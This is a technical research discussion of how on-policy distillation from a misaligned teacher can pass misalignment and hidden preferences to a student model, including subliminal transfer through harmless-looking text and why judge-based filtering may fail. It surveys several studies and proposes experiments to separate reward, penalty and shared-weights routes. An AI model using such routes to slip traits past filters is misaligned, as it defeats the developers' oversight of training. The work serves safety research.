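The screen removes mentions of bears from the text but doesn't change the teacher's probabilities. At every position, the full-vocabulary loss compares the two models' probabilities for all 50,304 tokens, including "bear". If the teacher gives "bear" a higher probability than the student does at some point in a passage about gardening, the update raises the student's probability for "bear", even though the passage never mentions bears.

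Tang, Anand and Paulo tested how much this matters with a top-K loss, which covers only the teacher's K most probable tokens at each position. This loss is a truncated forward KL, whereas their main experiments used reverse KL. The preference transferred at every value of K they could assess, and most strongly when K was between 5 and 30. The teacher put words related to its animal among its ten most probable tokens more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model did, but "bear" was not one of the 20 tokens that appeared in the teacher's top ten most often.

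They then set K to 10 and removed 43 tokens from the loss, covering the single-token spellings of ten animal names. Transfer fell sharply, but it stayed above the control level when teacher and student were both Pythia-160M. The remaining transfer could come from a hidden signal of the kind the subliminal-learning theorem describes, but the researchers can't rule out that it came from other words related to bears.

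The size of this effect depends on the loss. Suppose that at some position the student gives "bear" a probability of 0.1% and the teacher gives it 2%, with every other token's probability reduced by the same factor. The table shows the push on the logit of "bear" when the student writes a different word. These figures were calculated for this example and are not from the paper.

| Loss | Push on "bear" |
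|---|---|
| Forward KL, full vocabulary | 0.019 |
| Reverse KL, full vocabulary | 0.0030 |
| Sampled-token loss | 0.00002 |

Reverse KL gives a smaller push than forward KL because it multiplies the push by the student's probability of the word. The sampled-token loss never uses the teacher's probability for "bear". That word gains only because the loss slightly penalizes the word the student did write, which raises every unwritten word in proportion to its probability.

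The sampled-token loss matches the full-vocabulary reverse KL on average only because the student sometimes writes "bear" and gets a large reward. The screen deletes those samples, so it blocks most of this signal under a sampled-token loss but hardly any under a full-vocabulary loss.

Askin and colleagues' filtered OPD runs used the sampled-token loss, so probabilities for unwritten harmful words can explain little of the misalignment in those students. Their off-policy runs used the full vocabulary, so these probabilities could explain more of the misalignment there. Full-vocabulary OPD, which the DeepSeek-V4 report describes, would also expose the student to these probabilities, and filtering the text could not prevent it. Removing words from the loss would be hard too, because a harmful turn in an answer can begin with an ordinary word such as "just" or "never", so there is no equivalent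 of the list of 43 animal tokens.

A teacher's behaviour poorly predicted how much it would pass on. Tang, Anand and Paulo rebuilt the bear documents with the sentences about bears either at the start or at the end. The two sets of teachers were about equally biased, but students acquired far less of the preference from teachers whose documents had those sentences at the start. Writing the sentences in the first person produced the most biased teachers and the least transfer. These comparisons cover one animal and one small model, so the details may not generalise. If something similar holds for misalignment, two teachers with the same EM rate could pass on very different amounts of it.

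### Teachers and students with different base models

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, training on number sequences did not pass a preference from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5. Tang, Anand and Paulo used student-written text and a full-vocabulary loss, and the bear preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The pairs included Pythia models of different sizes, Pythia with AMD-OLMo-1B, and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student learned more from a teacher built on the other model than from one built on its own base model.

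This seems to contradict the distribution-shift account, which predicts weaker transfer when the base models differ. The probabilities of trait words may explain the discrepancy. The token "bear" stands for the same word in both models, so a student can learn from its raised probability whatever weights it started with. When the animal names were removed from the top-K loss, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but part of the effect remained between two copies of Pythia-160M. This test covers only one cross-model pair, but it suggests that explicit word probabilities account for most of the transfer between different models, and that any hidden signal requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights.

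The same researchers' experiments with number sequences fit this reading. In these, the student trains on text the teacher wrote and never sees a probability for any animal. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparable control, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the base models had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. So a shared starting point is not strictly necessary, but it makes a large difference when the student sees only text.

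In this setting they also got transfer with plain gradient descent on all of the student's weights, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* had failed to do. Cloud and colleagues' theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so this result removes one reason to doubt that the theorem is relevant to language models.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Models also became able to pass on a preference earlier in their original training than they became able to acquire one. A developer who tests one teacher on one student and finds no transfer therefore can't assume the teacher is safe for other students.

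### Rewards for nonsense words

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi remove the trait words completely. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, write lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. A judge gives each list a single score, the log-probability it assigns to that list. In the main experiments, the judge is a copy of the student's base model that has been given a preference, such as a love of elephants, through a system prompt or fine-tuning. Lists that contain the animal's name break the rules and get the lowest score in their group, and a valid list of numbers contains no letters.

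The students train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. It compares eight attempts at the same prompt, reinforces those that score above the group's average, and suppresses the rest. Much of the change in a student is unrelated to elephants, because the student also learns the format and drifts toward typical lists. Kim and Choi therefore pair each student with another that has the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favours a different animal. They measure transfer, $S$, as half the difference between the two students' changes in preference for the first animal over the second.

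The design has 48 cells, one for each combination of two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two cells because the untrained student broke the format rules too often. They found transfer in 17 of the other 46, always in the direction of the judge's preference, at a 5% false-discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the positive results). The remaining 29 cells don't show that transfer was absent, because some had as few as eight pairs of students.

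The effects are small. A fairly typical transfer of 0.035 means that the ratio between the two animals' probabilities differs by about 7% between the paired students. When the researchers sampled answers in 12 cells, the students' choice of animal shifted in two, but this result isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

#### Why a meaningless list can pass on a preference

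Kim and Choi derive a formula for the first training step:

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} d(c_i)\,k(c_i) = \eta N\,\mathrm{corr}(d,k)\,\sigma_d\,\sigma_k.$$

Here $c_i$ is one of the $N$ lists in the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a list $c$, $d(c)$ is half the difference between the two judges' scores after GRPO has standardised them within each group, and $k(c)$ measures how much more probable the list becomes when the student's weights move in the direction that favours the first animal. Their standard deviations are $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_k$. A preference passes to the student if the lists that its judge particularly favours also tend to have a high $k$.

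Suppose a sloth-loving judge gives slightly higher scores to invented words that contain the letters of "sloth". If the weight changes that make the student more likely to name sloths also make it more likely to write such words, rewarding the words will make it favour sloths more. If those changes make it less likely to write such words, the same reward will make it favour sloths less.

The judges preferred invented words that shared letters with their animal's name in all 22 cells that used such words. They differed in how much they favoured larger numbers, but these differences were unrelated to the animals' real sizes. Most of this bias seems to come from the animal's name being in the judge's prompt, since a judge told that it hates the animal had largely the same bias. The researchers retrained six cells with different prompts. Transfer occurred in five when the prompt told the judge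 that it loves the animal, in three when it told the judge that it hates the animal, and in two when it only mentioned the animal.

The formula has the same form as the expression derived earlier for OPD, $\mathbb{E}[R(x)\,a^\top g(x)]$, with $d$ in place of the log-ratio $R$ and $k$ in place of the overlap $a^\top g$. The experiment is evidence that this overlap can move a trait in a language model as well as in a small digit classifier. Across 40 pairs of animals with system-prompt judges, the correlation between $d$ and $k$ before training predicted the eventual transfer moderately well (a correlation of 0.63). But the formula covers only the first step. As the student changes, so do the lists it writes and the overlap. Late in training, the sign of the overlap matched the sign of the final transfer in 51 of 102 recorded pairs of students, which is no better than chance.

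#### Removing the difference between the judges

To test whether the judges' preferences cause the transfer, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list. They split each student's reward into the average of the two scores, $c$, and half the difference between them, $s$, and trained on

$$r = c + \alpha s.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the normal reward, and with $\alpha = 0$ the paired students get the same reward. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removed the transfer in both cells tested, though the students still changed as much overall and followed the format as well as before.

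This result was almost guaranteed, because two students with identical rewards should not differ on average. It is still a useful check that nothing else in the setup caused the measured difference. It also shows that a very small part of the reward can be enough to cause that difference, since the difference between the judges made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

The experiment doesn't fully fit either account of OPD. Training rewards the student's own samples, as in the rare-sample account, but none of them show the trait. Harmless text still passes the trait on, as in the distribution-shift account, though the student gets no information about which tokens the judge would have preferred. The two accounts can therefore overlap, and they don't cover every possibility. A misaligned teacher could reward harmless answers that happen to be linked to misalignment in the student's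 weights, and a filter for misaligned text would not remove them.

Unlike this reward, OPD's reward subtracts the student's own log-probability. In one condition, Kim and Choi subtracted the log-probability that the untrained student gives the list, which makes the reward equal to OPD's log-ratio at the first update. The student moved only about a sixth as far, but the preference still transferred.

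Transfer depended heavily on the choice of judge. The researchers found no cell with reliable transfer when the judge came from the other model family or was a larger model from either family. These judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals, but they gave high scores to different lists than the student's own base model did. This supports the explanation of the Pythia results above. When there are no trait words to learn from, transfer seems to require that teacher and student have closely related weights, as they do in Askin and colleagues' experiments.

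#### Judges that like rude or harsh answers

The paper's experiments closest to misalignment use judges with unpleasant dispositions. System prompts tell these judges that they love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and tell the paired judges that they love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still write only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi ran 12 experimental conditions with 40 pairs of students in each, and measured how the students described their own manner.

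At the end of training, the researchers found reliable transfer in six cells. The student moved toward its judge's disposition in four and away from it in two. A reward from a judge with a bad disposition therefore doesn't always make the student worse, since the effect depends on the overlap between the scores and the student's weights. The largest effect was in Qwen students whose judge favored harsh answers. When the researchers worked out which descriptions the students would choose, the choices moved toward the judge's disposition in three cells, by at most one percentage point.

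That is far from a student that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time. OPD might have a larger effect because it scores every token instead of giving a whole list one score, and because the text concerns subjects on which a misaligned teacher and an aligned student are likely to disagree. It is unknown whether these differences could turn a shift of one point into one of 30 or 40. The experiment shows that rewards on harmless samples can pass on a bad disposition, but it gives little reason to think that this process alone produces Askin and colleagues' results.

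### Does OPD teach skills or bring them out?

Researchers who use OPD to improve reasoning disagree in a similar way. Some think it gives the student new abilities, and others think it mostly makes the student use abilities it already has. The second view resembles the rare-sample account, with correct solutions in place of misaligned answers.

Letting the model try each problem many times can help show whether training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024. If training raises its success rate to 40%, a single attempt becomes much more likely to succeed, but pass@1024 barely changes. If the model initially solves a problem only once in a million attempts, it will probably fail all 1,024, so a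 large rise in pass@1024 on such problems would point to a new ability.

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with several teachers. The student trained with OPD had a clear advantage for up to about 64 attempts, but the model without OPD caught up with more attempts. They conclude that OPD helps a student find solutions it could already reach but doesn't expand the range of problems it can solve. But *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that in some settings the advantage from OPD lasts or even widens at large numbers of attempts, while in others the distilled student falls behind.

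Even if OPD only brings out existing abilities, that doesn't establish the rare-sample account. Chat models can probably produce misaligned answers already, so misalignment would count as an existing ability under either account. Pass@k shows that the student could have found the correct solutions by sampling, but not that rewards on those samples caused the improvement.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compares teachers with extra post-training to teachers that followed the same training recipe as the student. Distillation from the post-trained teachers worked even on a set of problems the teacher could never solve, while distillation from the same-recipe teachers failed even on problems they always solved. For a given teacher, problems it got wrong produced slightly larger gains than problems it got right.

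One of the post-trained teachers, JustRL-1.5B, is the student itself after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Askin and colleagues' teachers have the same relation to their students. In both cases, the results depended heavily on the choice of teacher and little on selecting training examples by their visible quality. This is the best support for the distribution-shift account in the reasoning literature. Still, a wrong solution can contain many good steps, and rewarding those visible steps would teach useful reasoning. A sensible answer about marriage may contain no comparable fragments of misalignment.

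#### Can a student improve without the teacher?

Ding and Zhang (2026) give a more radical answer in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* They looked at the log-ratios on the tokens of the student's final answers to mathematics problems, and called a log-ratio noisy if it was negative on a correct answer or positive on a wrong one. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 30.6% of the solutions had noisy log-ratios. With a 235-billion-parameter teacher, 50.6% did, because nearly all final answers got a negative log-ratio whether they were correct or not.

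Ding and Zhang then trained one student on all solutions, one only on those with noisy signals, and one only on the rest. All three reached similar accuracy after a similar number of updates. This resembles Askin and colleagues' filtering result, and adds that the students learned at about the same speed. It may not be surprising that the sorting had no effect, because it used only the sign of the scores on the final answer, which is a tiny part of a long solution. The scores on all the reasoning before it stayed in the training data.

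The researchers next examined which tokens mattered. About half had a log-ratio very close to zero, mostly because both models were almost certain of the next token. Training on only the 20% of tokens that the student gave the lowest probability worked as well as training on all of them. The researchers then dropped the teacher and gave each of those tokens a fixed reward of −0.5. The student improved about as much as it did under OPD. With a fixed reward of +0.2, its output degenerated into garbled text. A version of the negative reward that is stronger where the student is less certain beat OPD by almost 17 percentage points on AIME 2024, the same contest that the Qwen3 team used.

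Ding and Zhang infer that OPD improves reasoning largely by suppressing unlikely tokens, which requires no teacher. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B with its "thinking" mode (long reasoning before the answer) turned off. Its responses grew to about 12,000 tokens under both OPD and the fixed negative reward, so much of the gain may come from the student returning to a long reasoning style it had already learned.

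The failure of same-recipe teachers in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* also counts against a general claim that the teacher is unnecessary. Li and colleagues find that OPD succeeds only if the teacher and student have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher offers something the student hasn't already seen in training. Wang and colleagues found that their strongest teacher gave the worst results. It tended to give higher log-ratios to the student's wrong solutions than to its correct ones, and the student's score on AIME 2025 stayed near 2%.

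A fixed penalty on unlikely tokens can't replace the teacher in spreading misalignment, because it contains no information about whether an answer is harmful. In a student that is usually safe, the penalty would tend to suppress the unusual words that begin a harmful turn, making misaligned answers rarer. Suppressing unlikely tokens may explain much of what OPD does for mathematics, but the spread of misalignment must depend on how a misaligned teacher's scores differ from an ordinary teacher's.

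## Which experiments would separate the two accounts?

A misaligned teacher's scores could make a student misaligned by three routes, which can all operate in the same training run. In the reward route, misaligned completions become more common because the teacher gives them a higher probability than the student does. In the penalty route, aligned completions become less common because the teacher gives them a lower probability, and misaligned completions gain the probability they lose. In the shared-weights route, the teacher scores some harmless completions higher than others, and the weight changes that make the student produce the higher-scoring ones more often also change its answers elsewhere.

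The reward route is the rare-sample account. The penalty and shared-weights routes are both versions of the distribution-shift account, but only the shared-weights route depends on harmless text carrying a hidden signal.

The three routes correspond to three terms of the average OPD update on a prompt. Let $p$ be the student's probability of a misaligned completion, $R$ the log-ratio of a whole completion, $g$ the direction in weight space that makes that completion more probable, and $\bar R_h$ the average log-ratio of harmless completions. Combining the formulas from the earlier sections gives

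$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}} \;=\; \underbrace{p\,\mathbb{E}[R\,g \mid \text{misaligned}]}_{\text{reward}} \;\underbrace{-\;\bar R_h\,\nabla_\theta\, p}_{\text{penalty}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-p)\,\mathrm{Cov}_h(R,\,g)}_{\text{shared weights}}.$$

When the teacher is misaligned, $\bar R_h$ is usually negative, so the penalty term raises $p$. The covariance term depends only on how the log-ratio varies among harmless completions.

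Adding a constant to the log-ratios moves the boundary between reward and penalty. This matters once an experimenter deletes some completions, so any report of such an experiment should state exactly what the code subtracts from the reward.

A good experiment blocks one route and leaves the others open. Nobody appears to have published a full version of any of the designs below for misalignment, but closely related experiments exist for several of them.

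### Filtering, measured step by step

Askin and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered students only after three passes. A comparison early in training needs three groups of students with the same teachers, prompts and initial adapters:

- ordinary OPD
- OPD with the judge's filter
- OPD that deletes as many completions from each batch as the filter would, but picks them at random

The random deletions are the control, since they shrink the batches by the same amount without targeting misalignment. One pass takes about 150 updates, so the experimenter could measure the EM rate after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 updates, and then after each later pass.

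If the reward route dominates, the filtered students should fall behind the random-removal students at first and catch up later. In the two-answer example, the filter cuts the initial push to 15% of its full strength, or to 41% at the Llama students' rates. If either of the other routes dominates, the two groups' curves should match from the first measurement.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind for a planted behaviour. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the string "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples seeded the association, and reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to some of the completions that contained the string. Retraining without the completions that received the bonus lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing an equal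 number of other completions at random had no effect in any run.

That is the pattern we see when rewarding rare bad answers causes most of the effect. But the experiment was designed to have a concentrated cause, and misalignment under on-policy distillation may not have one.

### Filtering without the penalty

The experimenter can remove the penalty as well as the reward by filtering as before and subtracting the average reward of the kept completions for each prompt. This leaves only the covariance term. If students still become misaligned, the signal must come from the harmless completions, apart from any contribution by harmful ones the judge missed. If their misalignment rate stays near its starting level, the penalty probably explains the published filtering result.

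Two controls are necessary. One is filtered OPD with the plain log-ratio, which leaves the penalty in place. The other is unfiltered OPD with an average subtracted in the same way, to check that the subtraction alone doesn't disrupt training. The average subtracted from each completion's reward should exclude that completion, because with only four or five completions per prompt, including it would cancel part of its own reward.

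The subtraction works only if the reward is the log-ratio of the whole completion. Suppose a 200-token answer has a penalty of −0.68 at the one word where the teacher would have turned toward revenge, and log-ratios of zero everywhere else. Subtracting the per-token average of −0.0034 from each token's log-ratio leaves more than 99% of the penalty at that word. A token-by-token version of this experiment could therefore still produce misaligned students through the penalty while appearing to have removed it.

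Whole-completion rewards give much noisier gradients than per-token rewards. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the sampled-token gradient, in which the squared log-ratio multiplies the squared norm of each token's gradient. With a whole-completion reward, the sum of all the log-ratios multiplies every token's gradient, so the noise grows with the length of the answer. Batches of 64 completions instead of 8 would reduce the noise, provided that all the groups use them.

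*KL for a KL* (2026) proposes subtracting a baseline from the reward because the single-sample estimate in OPD is noisy enough to make training unstable. Adding a filter to code with such a baseline is a different experiment from adding one to code that uses the plain log-ratio.

### Training on the rejected completions

The reverse experiment trains a student only on the completions that the filter rejects. This leaves the reward route intact but removes the harmless completions that the other two routes depend on. A control student trains on an equal number of accepted completions, chosen at random.

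In the two-answer example, a student that trains only on its misaligned answers starts at 85% of the speed of ordinary OPD and reaches the same final rate. If the reward route dominates, real students trained this way should come close to that result. If the shared-weights route dominates, training on rejected completions should pass on only about as much misalignment as training on an equal number of accepted ones with similar log-ratios.

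Many of the rejected completions are probably borderline or incoherent, so the experimenter should separate answers that score below 30 for alignment from the rest. Even then, a positive result is somewhat ambiguous, because the teacher scores every token of a misaligned answer, including the sensible opening, and those tokens can also act through shared weights.

A stricter version replaces the teacher with a judge that reads each completion and gives misaligned ones a bonus and all others zero. A fixed bonus would push the student's misaligned rate, $p$, above the teacher's rate, $q$, so the bonus should shrink as $p$ rises, for instance by following $\ln(q/p)$. The control gives the same bonuses to randomly chosen completions. If the students trained with the judge become misaligned as quickly and as broadly as students under OPD, rewarding rare bad answers is enough to explain the effect.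 OpenAI's o3-mini experiments are the closest precedent.

A small change to this design gives the cleanest test of whether the shared-weights route is necessary. Misaligned completions keep their real log-ratios, and each harmless completion is scored with the average log-ratio of all harmless completions for the same prompt. This keeps the reward and the penalty but removes the teacher's preferences among harmless answers. It imitates the teacher discussed earlier that differs from the student only in giving misaligned answers more often. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* similarly uses artificial teachers to test whether the shape of the teacher's uncertainty causes the gains from OPD in reasoning.

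### Students with different starting rates

If misalignment spreads through answers the student already gives, then how often it gives misaligned answers before training should matter a lot. The table shows what to expect for three students. The last column comes from the two-answer example, with a teacher at 50% and ordinary gradient descent, so it is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Starting rate | Misaligned completions in 1,200 | Chance that a batch of 8 contains one | Updates needed to reach 10%, relative to the 5% student |
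|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 34% | 1 |
| 1% | 12 | 7.7% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 0.8% | 39 |

These counts assume the rate stays constant during the pass. AdamW would probably narrow the gaps in the last column, but a student starting at 0.1% should still be visibly slower.

The penalty route predicts a similar slowdown, since it too can only increase a probability that already exists. Under the reward route, repeated runs should differ widely, because a student at 0.1% has a 30% chance of writing no misaligned completions in its first 1,200. The penalty acts on every aligned completion, so its results should be more consistent. Under the shared-weights route, all three students should change at about the same speed.

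A little fine-tuning on good or bad answers would set the student's starting rate, but it would also move the student's weights away from the teacher's. To keep a shared starting point, the experimenter would have to build a new teacher from each adjusted student and bring all the teachers to the same EM rate.

An easier experiment is to start every student from the same weights and randomly discard misaligned completions until they make up 0.1%, 1% or 5% of the training data. This changes how often a student is rewarded for a misaligned answer but not its underlying probability of giving one, so only the account based on rewarding rare bad answers predicts that the students will differ.

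Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model already has some tendency towards it. Nautiyal's planted behaviour required the supervised warm-up, and Nautiyal cites work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which models trained with GRPO learned emergent misalignment only after a warm-up of roughly 100 examples.

### Frozen harmless completions

In another design, the untrained student writes completions once, a strict judge screens them, and people check a sample. The student then trains on this fixed set. This breaks the feedback loop, because the student never trains on anything it writes after training begins.

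One experiment would train some students with the sampled-token loss and others with the full-vocabulary reverse KL. Only the full-vocabulary loss includes the teacher's probabilities for harmful words that aren't in the text. If misalignment spreads through those probabilities, only the full-vocabulary students should become misaligned. If the penalty or shared weights are enough to spread it, both groups should become misaligned. A control student would train on the same text with a teacher that was fine-tuned on harmless data.

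Askin and colleagues have run part of this experiment. They sampled completions once from the aligned student, froze them, and trained the student on them for three passes with off-policy distillation, which matches the teacher's probabilities for the full vocabulary. This produced about as much misalignment as training on the teacher's text. For teachers that had learned to write bad summaries, for example, the Llama students' EM rate was 19.8% with frozen student text and 18.6% with teacher text. The feedback loop is therefore not needed to pass on misalignment when the loss covers the full vocabulary. The same run with screened text and a sampled-token loss is still missing.

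This experiment has to compute the loss on the tokens in the screened training text. The sampled version of the KL divergence in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* draws an additional token at each position, from the student for reverse KL and from the teacher for forward KL. That token may not appear in the text, so harmful words could still enter the loss after the text has been screened.

A small difference in misalignment between students trained with the two losses wouldn't prove much, because full-vocabulary training can be more effective in general. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), it raised Qwen3-4B's scores on two evaluations to 84.1 and 60.0, compared with 82.1 and 57.3 for the sampled-token loss. The experimenter should therefore compare the two groups of students at points where they are equally close to the teacher on harmless text.

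### A misaligned teacher from another base model

A teacher built on a different base model from the student's can still score bad answers above good ones, so the reward and penalty routes should still work, but the shared-weights route should mostly fail. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, when other models served as judges, their trait-related scores correlated at no more than 0.12 with those of the student's own base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting number sequences that Qwen had written under the same traits.

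The two models need compatible tokenizers. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are a good pair, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* has already distilled between them by using only the token IDs on which both tokenizers agree. The experiment should use the sampled-token loss, since explicit word probabilities seem to explain most of the cross-model transfer that the paper found with the full vocabulary.

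Most of the log-ratio would reflect ordinary differences between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. One way round this is to score each completion with two versions of the other model, one misaligned and one unmodified:

$$R(x) = \log \pi_{\text{misaligned}}(x) - \log \pi_{\text{unmodified}}(x).$$

If both versions came from the student's own base model, this reward would equal the OPD log-ratio at the first update, which would make the same-base and cross-base runs directly comparable. Unlike the OPD reward, it doesn't shrink as the student approaches the teacher, so the runs should stop early or include a penalty for moving too far.

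A failure to transfer could also mean that the student learned nothing from that teacher. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, trained two students with the same mathematics teacher, JustRL-1.5B. The model JustRL was built from learned well. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which gave much less probability to the teacher's preferred tokens, moved further away from the teacher at some positions. The experimenter should therefore check that the student also picks up something harmless, such as the teacher's formatting habits. If it doesn't, the failure to transfer is weak evidence about misalignment.

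Askin and colleagues varied which model wrote the text but not the teacher's base model. With a fixed Qwen3-14B teacher and off-policy distillation, the average EM rate was 62.4% on text from Qwen and 58.9% on text from Llama.

### Tracing which completions do the work

The remaining design needs no intervention, only a record of each completion, its judge scores and its log-ratio during an ordinary OPD run. The misaligned completions' share of the total squared log-ratio estimates how much they contribute to the push toward the teacher.

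The experimenter should also measure the gradient along a misalignment direction $a$, because a push toward the teacher isn't necessarily a push toward misalignment. Askin and colleagues' dataset has an aligned and a misaligned answer to every prompt, so $a$ could be the gradient of the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, averaged over held-out prompts. Each training completion contributes $R(x)\,a^\top g(x)$, and the experimenter would compute the misaligned completions' share of the sum. Subtracting $\bar R_h$ from the harmless log-ratios shows how much of the harmless completions' share is penalty.

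The method in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* moves the student's weights slightly along $a$, then slightly the opposite way, and compares each completion's log-probability in the two cases. This takes less compute than calculating a gradient for every completion.

#### What attribution methods have found

Data attribution traces a behaviour to the training examples that caused it. Most methods assume a fixed dataset, which on-policy training doesn't have. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) deals with this by treating each round of reinforcement learning separately, since the data stay fixed within a round. It adapts TracIn, which compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the behaviour. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution to filter a language model's completions before each update. A similar filter could remove the completions that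 contribute most to misalignment, regardless of how a judge rates their content. If this prevented misalignment in the student and most of the removed text was harmless, that would be strong evidence for the shared-weights route.

Zhang and colleagues have done the closest analysis for OPD itself. In actual training, the probability of a sampled token moved in the direction set by the sign of its log-ratio only about half the time. When an update used a single token position, the agreement was close to 100%, and it fell as they added positions. The effect of position $j$ on the log-probability at position $i$ is approximately

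$$M_{ij} = \eta\, A_j\, \langle h_i, h_j\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_j$ is the log-ratio at position $j$, and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the gradients of the two tokens' log-probabilities.

Updates on one piece of text therefore routinely override the effect of the teacher's score on another. That makes the shared-weights route more plausible, but the influence can also be very concentrated. Among 200 positions in one batch, a single end-of-text token with a log-ratio of −22.5 accounted for 32% of the effect on other positions. A few misaligned tokens could dominate in the same way. To tell whether harmless text or misaligned text has more influence, a researcher could place the harmful words of held-out answers at $i$ and add up the effects of each kind of training text separately.

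Armandpour and colleagues compare each token's distillation gradient with an ideal gradient that would improve the student's success rate. In reasoning tasks, the teacher's guidance was more reliable on the student's wrong solutions than on its correct ones. By loose analogy, a misaligned teacher may push the student toward misalignment most consistently on aligned answers, which the teacher would have written differently, but nobody has measured this.

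Nautiyal's results are a warning about all such measurements. Because the cause of the planted behaviour was known, he could check whether attribution methods found it:

- Ranking training steps by the size of their gradient, with no reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. It matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs.
- The average log-probability of a completion predicted whether it contained the behaviour at least as well as the gradient methods did.
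- With that controlled, results for individual completions changed from run to run, and even between two sets of samples from the same checkpoint.

In all three runs, the gradient of the planted string aligned with a target built from places where the string occurred in the model's own answers (cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.30). A target that put the string at the start of a reply failed. The misalignment direction should therefore come from harmful words in the student's own answers, and the analysis should be done token by token.

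The optimiser complicates these experiments because it can change how much each path through the network contributes to an update. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* found that one path accounted for 76–85% of the plain gradient but only 0.6–13% of the update that AdamW made. When the paper's formula used the actual weight changes between saved checkpoints, it predicted the direction of the next change in preference in 59 of 60 intervals. An OPD study should save checkpoints often enough to use the actual weight changes too.

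### The predictions side by side

Each column assumes that one route accounts for nearly all of the misalignment passed on. Mixed results are likely, and in that case the sizes of the effects matter more than whether they appear.

| Experiment | Reward on misaligned samples | Penalty on aligned samples | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter compared with random removal | Filtered students lag early | No lag | No lag |
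| Filter, with the kept average subtracted | Students stay near their starting rate | Students stay near their starting rate | Students become misaligned |
| Rejected completions only | Almost as fast as ordinary OPD | Little change | No more than with equally many harmless completions |
| Bonus for misaligned completions only | Early rise like ordinary OPD | Little change | Little change |
| Starting rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% | Very slow from 0.1%, runs differ widely | Very slow from 0.1%, runs agree | Similar speed from all three |
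| Frozen harmless completions | Rise only with the full-vocabulary loss | Rise with both losses | Rise with both losses |
| Teacher from another base model | About the same as with the student's own base model | About the same | Much less misalignment |
| Gradient along a misalignment direction | Mostly from misaligned completions | Mostly from harmless ones, until the average is subtracted | Mostly from harmless ones, even with the average subtracted |

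The two filtering experiments are probably the most useful pair. The comparison with random removal shows whether the reward route matters, and subtracting the kept average separates the penalty from shared weights. The starting-rate experiment and the gradient measurement can each separate all three routes, but the gradient measurement is the hardest to trust. The starting-rate experiment needs many runs to tell the reward from the penalty, because their predictions differ mainly in how much the runs vary.

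### How many runs would it take?

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a difference $\delta$ between the average EM rates of two groups of students, and rates within a group have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds (runs that differ only in their random choices). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

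students. Take $\sigma = 4$ percentage points and $\delta = 5$. Then $n$ is 15.7 × 16 / 25, or 10, and the correction for small samples raises it to 12. The next table gives corrected numbers for other differences.

| Difference in EM rate | Students per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 |
| 5 points | 12 |
| 2 points | 64 |
| 1 point | 253 |

Pairing the runs makes a difference much easier to detect. If the two students in each pair share a teacher, prompt order and initial adapter, and their final rates correlate at 0.5, eight pairs are enough to detect a difference of 5 points.

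The value of 4 for $\sigma$ is a guess, because Askin and colleagues don't report variation between seeds. Counting error contributes little, since 4,800 answers per student give a standard error of about 0.7 points at a rate of 38%. Variation between training runs may be much larger. Nautiyal's planted behaviour appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts in three runs with identical settings. If $\sigma$ were 15 points, detecting a difference of 5 points would take more than 140 students per group, so a pilot with four or five seeds should come first to estimate $\sigma$.

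Unreported differences in settings can also change the results by as much as the effect itself. Askin and colleagues report final rates for Llama and Qwen twice, in their main results and in a breakdown by pass. Both sets of figures describe the best runs after three passes, but the rates in the breakdown are 1 to 4 points higher for all three training methods.

Showing that two groups are the same takes more data than showing that they differ. With $\sigma = 4$, an experimenter would need a little over 30 students per group to establish that filtering changes the final rate by less than 3 points. The experiments that switch off two routes at once could produce a gap of 20 or 30 points, which three or four seeds would be enough to detect.

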